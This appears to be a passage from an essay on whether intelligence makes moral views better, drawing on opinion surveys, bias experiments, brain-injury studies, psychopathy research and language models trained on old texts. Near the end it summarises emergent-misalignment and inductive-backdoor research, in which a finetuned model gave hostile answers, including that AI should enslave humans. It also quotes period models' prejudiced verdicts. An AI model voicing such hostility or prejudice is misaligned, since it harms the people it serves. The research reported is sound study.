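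Zaller found that the most attentive citizens are the first to absorb a consensus among elites, but when elites divide, attentive liberals and conservatives follow their own leaders and move apart. American opinion on the Vietnam War shifted from the first pattern to the second. In the mid-1960s, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support the war, but by 1970 well-informed liberals had turned against it, though they had not become less attentive or less able. Attention to politics is different from intelligence, although abler people tend to know more about politics.

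In 2011, Michael Woodley, an intelligence researcher, applied a similar idea to ability and called it *cultural mediation*. In his view, more intelligent people are quicker to detect which values their society rewards and to see the advantages of adopting them. Isen and colleagues consider a version of this explanation for their own results, since opinions favouring social change carry great prestige at American universities.

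Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, propose instead that able people are better at understanding moral arguments. Nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, but conservatives also give weight to authority, loyalty and purity, which many liberals hardly value. Arguments about harm, fairness or liberty can therefore persuade almost anyone, unlike arguments about authority or purity. Over time, opinion should move towards the side with more of the widely accepted arguments. Able people should get there sooner because they more easily recognize what kind of argument they are hearing and which opinion it supports.

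To measure this, the researchers gave people a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and asked which ones applied to each side of an issue. For each widely accepted argument, they took the share of people who thought it supported the policy and subtracted the share who thought it counted against the policy. For example, if 60 percent thought an argument about rights supported the policy and 20 percent thought it counted against the policy, the difference would be 0.4. The average of these differences is the policy's argument advantage, which can range from −1 to 1.

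Eriksson and colleagues compared the argument advantage of 35 policies with answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from 1974 to 2018. Policies with an argument advantage tended to gain support over those years (r = 0.79). They were also more popular among liberals (r = 0.80) and among people who did well on a ten-word vocabulary test (r = 0.85). Support for legal abortion for any woman who wants it, a policy with an argument advantage, rose from 35 percent in 1978 to 52 percent in 2018. Support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries, a policy with a disadvantage, fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018.

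These correlations are much higher than the 0.2 between intelligence and tolerance because they are across policies, whereas the 0.2 is across people. The 0.85 means that argument advantage predicts very well which policies able people favour more than other people do, but it does not mean that vocabulary predicts a person's view on abortion very well.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

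Cultural mediation and the argument model both predict that able Americans today will be more tolerant than their neighbours. They differ about other cases.

| Case | Cultural mediation | Argument model |
|---|---|---|
| Respected people are prejudiced | Able people are at least as prejudiced as others | Able people are less prejudiced, if they hear the arguments |
| A country's norms are changing | Able people change after they notice the new norm | Able people can change before there is a new norm |
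| Liberals and conservatives in one country | Depends on whether people follow national norms or their own side's | Ability makes more difference among liberals |

Weil's surveys come closest to testing the case of prejudiced norms, and they favour cultural mediation. Educated Americans in 1945 and educated West Germans in 1966 could follow an argument at least as well as less educated people in their countries, but they were hardly less likely to say that Jews had too much power. A defender of the argument model can answer that Weil measured education rather than intelligence, and that many of his respondents may rarely have heard the case against antisemitism. The model also concerns moral policies, and the claim that Jews have too much power is not a policy. Refusing to vote for a Jewish candidate is closer to one, and on that question West German graduates in 1960 again differed little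 from the least educated (44 against 45 percent).

The college study also fits cultural mediation somewhat better. Able 17-year-olds were no less traditional than their classmates, and able people who never went to college were no less traditional than their neighbours at 29. The argument model predicts a difference in both cases, because people hear arguments about morality outside college, from friends, television and teachers. If able people instead follow the norms around them, it makes sense that their views changed when they entered an institution with different norms. But college also exposes students to many more arguments than they would otherwise hear, and teaches them to take arguments seriously.

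The argument model is better at predicting how liberals and conservatives differ. As it predicts, ability made more difference to liberals' opinions. Conservatives with high and low vocabulary scores supported legal abortion about equally, but among people who called themselves extremely liberal, those with high scores supported it much more than those with low scores. Eriksson and colleagues say this pattern rules out the idea that liberal opinions simply appeal more to clever people.

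Able conservatives were not more opposed to abortion than other conservatives, but this does not rule out cultural mediation. Able people may be quicker to learn what their political side is supposed to think, which would make able conservatives more opposed to abortion. But they also live in the wider society, and if its norms pulled them the other way, the two influences could have cancelled out. A study could test this by comparing conservatives who mix mainly with each other to those who work or study among liberals.

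Cultural mediation has a larger gap, because it does not explain where norms come from or which way they will move. Someone who is good at detecting norms can learn a cruel norm as easily as a kind one. Eriksson and colleagues make this objection to theories like Zaller's, which explain public opinion by elite opinion but do not explain elite opinion. In their model, politicians and professors hear arguments and change their minds like anyone else.

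The direction of change seems partly predictable. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson used argument advantage and survey results up to 2010 to predict support for 63 opinions in 2018. Their typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 from assuming no change and 5.3 from extending each opinion's past trend. When they started from 2016 instead, argument advantage did no better than past trends, since opinions had little time to move.

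Their test has a weakness, however, because the people who rated the arguments had already lived through most of the changes the researchers wanted to explain. Men and women, old and young, and liberals and conservatives gave very similar ratings, and so did people in Brazil and Israel, but they all rated the arguments within the same few years. Americans who opposed interracial marriage in the 1950s often said that it would harm the children, and nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm. Raters at the time might have thought this a strong reason against such marriages, while most raters today would blame any harm on other people's prejudice.

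If people in 1958 would have rated the arguments about interracial marriage as people do now, the arguments for it already had the advantage, and the most able Americans had a reason to accept it whether or not others approved. If they would have rated the arguments differently, argument advantage depends partly on the era, and skill at following arguments could have led an able person to either side. Researchers could investigate this by collecting arguments from 1950s newspapers, sermons and court cases and counting how often each side appealed to harm, fairness and liberty.

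## Experiments and clinical cases on reasoning and moral judgement

The argument model assumes that able people will accept a good argument even when it contradicts what they already believe. Psychologists have tested this by giving people evidence or arguments on subjects they already have opinions about, and checking whether those who do well on ability tests judge the material more fairly.

### Myside bias

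Myside bias is the tendency to find, judge and test evidence in a way that favours the opinion one already holds. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments on whether more intelligent people have less of it, and concludes that intelligence makes almost no difference.

In one experiment, students wrote arguments for and against proposals such as letting people sell their organs. Most wrote more arguments for their own side, and the imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability. The psychologist David Perkins had earlier found that more intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less effect on how many they produced against their own position.

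Another experiment concealed its purpose better by showing each participant only one of two versions, so nobody had an obvious cue that they might be applying a double standard. One group read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. About 78 percent supported the ban. The other group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American vehicle that Germany was considering banning, and only 51 percent supported that ban. The statistic was a real one about the Explorer. Participants above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

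Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their opinions aside. In some logic problems, for example, people are told to assume that everything smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and are then asked whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this despite knowing that the conclusion is false. They are better able to reason against their own beliefs, but people are rarely instructed to do so outside a courtroom.

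Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, which makes any correlation with intelligence look smaller. But if students' scores vary two-thirds as much, a true correlation of 0.2 would shrink only to about 0.13. Several of the correlations in these studies were zero, so the narrow range of ability probably doesn't explain the whole result.

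Intelligence can help people judge opposing arguments. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski asked people to criticize flawed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. People with higher verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds, but they were still harsher on the experiments they disagreed with, by as much as everyone else. An intelligent slaveholder might have understood an abolitionist's case better than his neighbours did, but also thought of more replies to it. These experiments each lasted an hour or so, so they can't show whether the better understanding or the extra replies would matter more over a lifetime.

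Myside bias also helps people keep good opinions. An intelligent abolitionist would presumably have been as one-sided as an intelligent slaveholder, so the bias can help explain why people keep the moral outlook they were taught, but not why they were taught that outlook.

### Numerate people and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill with numbers could make bias worse. They gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The trial counts against the cream, because 75 percent of its users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. Someone who looks only at the largest number may think the cream works. Numerate people were more likely to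 interpret the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In some versions crime had fallen in cities with the ban, and in others it had risen. Liberals and conservatives were now more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was about 45 percentage points among the most numerate participants and about 25 points among the less numerate.

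Kahan and his colleagues think that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to stay in line with their political group. A numerate conservative can stop after a first glance if the data seem to show that a gun ban increased crime, but he checks the percentages if the ban seems to have worked.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found a similar pattern with figures about climate change, but Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. It is therefore doubtful that numerate people are more biased, but even the failed replication did not find that they were less biased, which agrees with the research on myside bias.

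The original result also has a more innocent explanation. It is sensible to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, so someone with good reason to believe that gun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a table that suggests otherwise. Whether a ban reduces crime is a factual question rather than a moral one, but it matters here because many moral views depend on factual claims, as Hume's view of Africans did.

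### Philosophers and the order of dilemmas

Moral philosophers have more practice than anyone at reasoning about right and wrong, so they might judge moral cases more consistently than other people. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one.

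In the Switch version, the person acting diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, he shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, he pulls a lever that drops someone into its path through a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of neutral. Those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The order also changed how many people thought the two actions were morally equal (see table).

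| Group and dilemmas | Rated them equal, Switch first | Rated them equal, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order of the cases shifted philosophers' judgements about as much as other academics'. The larger shift among ethics professors may be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred of them, but they showed no sign of being immune. Having a settled opinion beforehand did not reduce the effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the order affected them just as much.

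Wording also affected people's choices. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79 percent did. Among other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. One possible defence of this shift is that "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, which would make the safe option better than it looks. But philosophers familiar with this kind of problem, who presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, were no less affected by the wording.

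According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that the order of dilemmas affects philosophers' judgments. The evidence that it affects the general principles they endorse is weaker. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the dilemmas changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect by 16 percentage points. This doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In a later study, support was 59 percent with one order and 62 percent with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

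The study compares highly educated people with and without philosophical training, so it doesn't show whether intelligent people are steadier in their judgements than others. The trolley problem is also famous because the arguments on each side are so evenly balanced that a small influence can change someone's answer. Few of these philosophers would change their minds about slavery because of the order of the questions. But their training evidently doesn't protect them from irrelevant influences in hard cases, and slavery may have seemed a hard case to someone whose teachers and friends all defended it.

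### Moral arguments that change opinions

Arguments sometimes change people's minds. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could move people of any political outlook, whereas arguments about authority, loyalty and purity moved conservatives. In general, people responded to arguments that matched what they already considered morally relevant.

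This experiment directly supports the argument model's account of which arguments persuade whom, whereas the surveys of public opinion supported it only indirectly. But according to the model, able people also change their opinions sooner, and Jansson and Strimling's finding is about people's moral concerns and ideology, not their intelligence. To test this, researchers would have to measure participants' intelligence, give everyone the same arguments and see who changed their minds.

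Schwitzgebel has found that arguments can also affect behaviour. He, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. In the group that discussed meat, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent. These students could also watch a video promoting vegetarianism, so the philosophical argument may not account for the whole effect.

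These results are compatible with myside bias, which makes people slow to accept opposing arguments but doesn't prevent them from being persuaded. Whether an argument persuades them seems to depend on whether it appeals to something they already care about. Most students already disliked cruelty to animals, and the discussion may have shown them that the food they ate involved it. The same argument would probably not persuade someone who did not care about suffering at all.

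### Brain damage in adults

Some people lose much of their capacity for compassion and guilt after a brain injury without becoming less intelligent. Studying them can show how reasoning affects moral judgement when the feelings that normally accompany reasoning are weak.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain that is involved in emotion. A burst blood vessel had caused the damage in four of them, and the other two had had surgery for tumours. Their IQs were 84, 91, 104, 106, 109 and 143. A clinician who did not know the researchers' hypothesis rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from relatives. Five of the six, including the patient with an IQ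 of 143, received the worst possible rating on all three.

The patients answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. On questions with no moral content, and on dilemmas such as Switch, the patients answered much like everyone else. They differed only on hard dilemmas that involved harming somebody directly. Like almost anyone, all six rejected abandoning a baby merely to avoid the trouble of looking after it, but they were more likely than the other participants to approve of smothering a baby to save a group of people.

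Across the 13 hard dilemmas, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if a healthy person had a 20 percent chance of approving, a patient would have about a 54 percent chance.

Koenigs and his colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary moral rules, including not to harm people and that saving more lives is better. Most people feel horror at the thought of smothering a baby, and this horror helps them decide when the two rules conflict. Without it, the patients gave more weight to the number of lives saved. If that is right, people who are equally intelligent and know the same rules can reach different moral judgements because they feel differently.

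The study had only six patients, and nobody had given them these dilemmas before they were injured. But other groups have found the same pattern. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two more studies of patients with damage to this region, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* mentions the same pattern in people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

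The pattern is better established than its explanation. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, points out that such patients don't choose by unemotional calculation when real money is involved. In a game where one player offers to split a sum and the other can accept or reject the offer, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although this left them with nothing. Koenigs and his colleagues reply that the damage weakens feelings for other people but also makes anger harder to control. The review adds that the patients were asked what someone *ought* to do in the dilemmas, and that nobody knows what they would do if they faced one.

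*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, describes evidence that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage judge actions mostly by their outcomes and overlook what people intended. It suggests that these patients also can't foresee the effects of what they do or respond to them emotionally. Someone who can't vividly imagine smothering a baby may approve of it more readily without caring any less about babies. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, had the opposite effect. Those patients were less willing than other people to sacrifice one person for several, and they showed stronger emotional arousal. Moral judgement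 depends on several abilities that an IQ score doesn't capture.

The patients in the first study did not necessarily make worse moral judgements than other people, since many utilitarians would also approve of smothering the baby if everyone would otherwise die.

### Brain damage in infancy

Brain damage seems to have more serious effects when it happens early in life. In 1999, Steven Anderson and other researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults with damage to the front of the brain. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had had surgery to remove a brain tumour at three months.

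Both had normal measured intelligence, scoring between the 25th and 75th percentiles on the six parts of the Wechsler test that the researchers reported. The woman's teachers thought her intelligent and academically capable. But she stole from her family, shoplifted, lied constantly and had no friends. The man also lied and stole, ran up large debts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed any guilt. Their college-educated parents had given them stable homes, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

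The two younger patients' moral reasoning was impaired as well as their behaviour. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they reasoned like ten-year-olds, mainly about how to avoid punishment. People injured as adults can usually still explain what is right, even if they behave badly. The researchers suggested that these two patients might never have learned it.

These cases show that ordinary test scores don't guarantee an ordinary moral outlook. They are weaker evidence that intelligence and values are independent, because the damage may have affected how the patients learned. In a card game, both patients kept choosing the decks that paid well at first but lost more in the long run, and unlike healthy players, they didn't begin to sweat slightly before a risky choice. As children, they had hardly responded to correction. If children learn morality partly through praise, blame and punishment,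 those who can't learn from consequences will learn less of it.

Intelligence includes the ability to learn, so one could argue that the patients lacked an important part of intelligence that the tests missed. Both also did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. That would make them poor examples of great intelligence without morality, but their arithmetic, memory and verbal reasoning were ordinary, and those abilities did little to compensate.

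Early damage of this kind doesn't always lead to this outcome either. Iowa researchers examined seven people who had it. Five had serious social problems despite normal intelligence, a sixth also had wider intellectual problems, and the seventh had no significant impairment.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the typical features of psychopaths in 1941, and films have made the psychopathic criminal genius a familiar figure. Psychopathy resembles the effects of early brain damage, but the neuropsychologist Daniel Tranel says that a typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a scan (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*).

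Studies comparing psychopathy with intelligence can include far more people than studies of a particular brain injury. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation, but it left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who probably include many of the most psychopathic people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) included both groups. Among 27,094 people, the correlation was −0.07, so more intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic on average. The link was a little stronger for antisocial personality disorder (−0.13), a diagnosis based more on behaviour.

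With a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the less psychopathic one about 52 percent of the time. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 7 in 1,000 people with an IQ of 130 would be among the most psychopathic 1 percent of the population, compared with 10 in 1,000 people overall. High intelligence would therefore reduce the risk slightly, but there would still be many highly intelligent psychopaths.

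Even this weak link may have more to do with conduct than with callousness. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole, but it found a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial behaviour that forms part of psychopathy. A history of crime raises people's scores on that part, and more intelligent psychopaths may avoid conviction more often. If so, studies of prisoners would miss them and make psychopaths look less intelligent than they are.

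These findings are a problem for the idea that intelligent people come to care about others because they understand more. Psychopaths often seem to know that they are hurting someone, though they may understand less than they appear to. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of research on empathy, reports a correlation of −0.23 between psychopathy and cognitive empathy, the ability to grasp what other people think and feel. This correlation is still weak, but it is about three times as strong as the one between psychopathy and intelligence.

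Some of what looks like indifference in psychopaths may therefore be a failure to notice or imagine what others are going through. A defender of the convergence claim could say that such people are not yet informed enough to count against it. That reply is harder to make about a psychopath who understands other people's suffering as well as anyone and is still unmoved. With a correlation this weak, there could be many such psychopaths.

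## Language models trained on the texts of different eras

Studies of people can't fully separate what an era taught them from what they brought to it, because nobody can raise the same child in both 1900 and 2000. Researchers can come closer with language models, the systems behind chatbots. They can train two otherwise identical models on writing from different eras and ask both the same moral questions. They can also train a small and a large model on the same writing and see whether the more capable one moves further from the norms of its era.

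A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text, while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (parameters) to make the predictions more accurate. To predict the text of a 1905 newspaper well, the model has to learn the opinions such a newspaper would print as well as the grammar.

Telling a modern model to write like someone from 1913 would be cheaper than training a new one on old texts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this approach by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program they had trained to date prose most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples of period writing. Further training on period passages helped, but when experts had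 to pick the genuine period answer from a set of four, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's answer 30 percent of the time. Underwood and his colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may need a historically bounded language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date.

### Three families of period models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the best known of these models, on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from books in Harvard's library (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Kocur built three much smaller Polish models, mainly from newspapers and magazines (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

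| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English, up to the end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700 to 1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, 1800 to 1918 |

The largest Polish model shows how completely a model can lack knowledge of later events. Given a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

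Later text is hard to keep out of a period model's training data. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Chinese model meant to be trained only on texts written by 1840. The first version's training data included very little written after 1644, but it did include some twentieth-century material. One cause was a program that dated books by the first dynasty name it found. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Talkie also contains some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Leaks like these should make a period model's morals look more modern than its era's, so they can't explain why its answers look old-fashioned.

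### What talkie answers to moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, collected moral verdicts from talkie and from GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. They took twelve questions from old American opinion surveys and turned each into a sentence for the model to finish with a judgement and a reason. The subjects were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
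- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, sex between people of the same sex, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- interracial marriage
- the death penalty, hitting children who misbehave, and police permits for buying guns

The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. The paper quotes three of talkie's answers. According to these answers, the death penalty for murder is justifiable because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished", hitting a misbehaving child is justifiable because this "prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races is unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

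The last answer would have seemed unremarkable to most Americans in 1958, when Gallup found that only 4 percent approved of such marriages. Its prediction that the couples will be unhappy is an argument about harm, one of the kinds of argument that are widely accepted in Eriksson and colleagues' model. Talkie's answer is a small sign that people in 1930 might have sorted the arguments differently from people today.

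The figure of ten out of twelve exaggerates how far the two models disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues looked for contested questions and ranked some candidates by how far American opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they made it choose. For each question, they sampled 25 answers and generally kept one from the side that came up more often. On euthanasia and hitting children, the answers fell on both sides, so a single answer doesn't show the split.

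They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls, all from after 1930. Talkie agreed with the majority on five of eight questions. Random guessing would do at least that well 36 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie reflects what the public believed.

Besides coming from a different era, GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie, and OpenAI trained it to behave in particular ways. Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of talkie that allows a fairer comparison. It has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on text from the modern web. The developers' download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for this purpose. If talkie and its twin differed as much in their answers about the twelve sentences as talkie and GPT-5.5 did, the obvious cause would be their training text.

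Yakura and colleagues mainly studied how people see the past. They had 240 British and American adults talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. This belief disappeared among those who used talkie, because their average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The belief hardly changed in the GPT-5.5 group. So talkie's answers can change someone's picture of 1930, but they could do that even if they were unrepresentative of the period.

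In their conversations, the participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted it when judging particular groups. Kleingeld finds the same contradiction in Kant. Talkie's contradiction is fairly simple to explain. The books and newspapers it was trained on contain both the principle of equality and prejudice against particular groups, and nothing in its training rewards it for reconciling them.

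### A larger and a smaller model of the same era

The Polish models allow the second kind of comparison, between systems that differ in capability but were trained on the same text. Kocur trained all three for the same number of steps. The larger ones predict unseen text from the period more accurately and write more coherent stories, though even the largest makes mistakes, such as having a servant enter a room and then knock.

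Kocur gave the two larger models the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a common newspaper topic in what was then a province of Austria-Hungary. The model with 107 million parameters produced a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The model with 349 million parameters produced demographic commentary on Jewish schooling and population. Its text gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there as 82,000.

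Kocur reports only one sample from each model, and another draw might have reversed the contrast. The samples are therefore weak evidence that the larger model had the same prejudice in a more scholarly form, as Kant's prejudice was more scholarly than a planter's. Such a finding would fit the suspicion that intelligence mostly makes prejudice more sophisticated. The phrase also makes hostility more likely, because it presents Jews as a problem to be solved. The larger model's text adopts this framing and includes invented statistics, but the published extract contains no open insult.

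Prompts that mention no group are a better test. Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of such prompts from the larger model, and 12.4 percent mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group, compared with 12.8 percent for the smaller model. He read 32 of the larger model's 320 continuations that mentioned a group and judged three of them prejudiced. If those 32 were typical, about 1 percent of all its continuations would be prejudiced, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower. He did not read the smaller model's continuations, so nobody knows which model's output is more prejudiced. Five modern AI systems judged an earlier set of the larger model's passages, but they disagreed too much to help, and the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent.

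There is also reason to expect larger period models to be more faithful to their era. Training rewards a model for predicting its texts, so a model that is more capable in this sense has learned those texts better, including their prejudices. For a model with no other training, becoming more capable is nearly the same as becoming better at imitating its texts, whereas a person can become more intelligent without getting better at imitating the writing of their time.

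### Size and values in modern models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied modern models of many sizes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. More capable models were more consistent. For example, if they chose A over B and B over C, they were more likely to choose A over C. Their preferences were also more similar to one another's than those of less capable models.

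The models' agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, though it looks like support for the convergence claim. Agreement among able people who learned their morals from the same books would be weak evidence too. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learned from overlapping text. Levine and colleagues likewise point out that all modern models are closely related, because they were trained on the web either directly or through text that other models produced. The safety training that Myers and Everett stress may also make the models more alike.

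Models trained on text from different eras could separate these explanations. Suppose researchers trained small and large models on text from 1850, 1913 and 2020. If the large models agreed with one another across eras more than the small ones did, that would be evidence of convergence. If each large model instead matched the norms of its own era more closely than the small one did, the agreement among today's models would probably reflect their shared training data.

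Consistent values aren't necessarily good either. GPT-4o's choices in the same study gave a life in some countries several times the implied value of a life in others. Some of these preferences may come from the method, because a model that has to pick between two outcomes can't easily rate them as equally bad. GPT-5.5's tendency not to take sides on the twelve moral questions suggests that forcing a choice affects the results.

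### Changing a model's values by retraining it

Retraining can change a model's values without making it much more or less capable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user wasn't told about. The examples didn't discuss morality. Yet when asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates as high as 50 percent in a newer model.

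The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become hostile. One plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to write like a person who secretly harms others, and to adopt such a person's other opinions as well.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and other colleagues later found a similar effect with historical eras. They retrained a modern model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

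A few thousand examples are a tiny addition to a model's original training, so they can hardly have changed its general ability much. These experiments therefore resemble the cases of adult brain damage, in which moral judgement changed while measured intelligence stayed ordinary. The experiments count against the idea that a system's level of ability determines its values. They also suggest that values are linked to one another, at least in systems that learn from human writing, because a small amount of training on code or birds changed many other attitudes.

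Retraining a modern model on old texts is a less reliable way to recreate the morals of an era. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They also built a 5,104-question test that measures each model on 19 dimensions, such as which moral rules its answers favour in a dilemma. A researcher could use these models to test whether the larger one for each century is closer than the smaller one to the morals of later centuries. But Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern web before it was retrained on historical text. If the larger fifteenth-century model's answers opposed burning heretics, the reason might be that it had retained more of its training on the web.

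### Weak reasoning and missing voices

Period models are too weak to show whether a powerful mind would see past the norms of its era. Luo and colleagues tested several models on hard school science questions, most of which have four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent and talkie 35.6 percent. Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025 with under a third of talkie's parameters, scored 51.6 percent.

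Part of this difference arises because the period models can't know about later discoveries. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between talkie and its modern twin shrank by about half. They suspect that scanning errors and the subjects that old texts cover explain part of the rest. In one experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine scans of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though still far weaker than the best models of 2026.

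Even a powerful period model would have learned from what people published, which differs from what most people thought. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving texts come disproportionately from literate people with ties to institutions. The available text also depends on what later institutions chose to preserve and scan. A single library in Kraków supplied nearly four fifths of the Polish text. *Chronologic* (2026), which proposes a test of how well language models represent the past, adds that compressing many documents into one model may smooth out the differences between them. A model of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania might answer like a typical Quaker merchant and almost never like Benjamin Lay.

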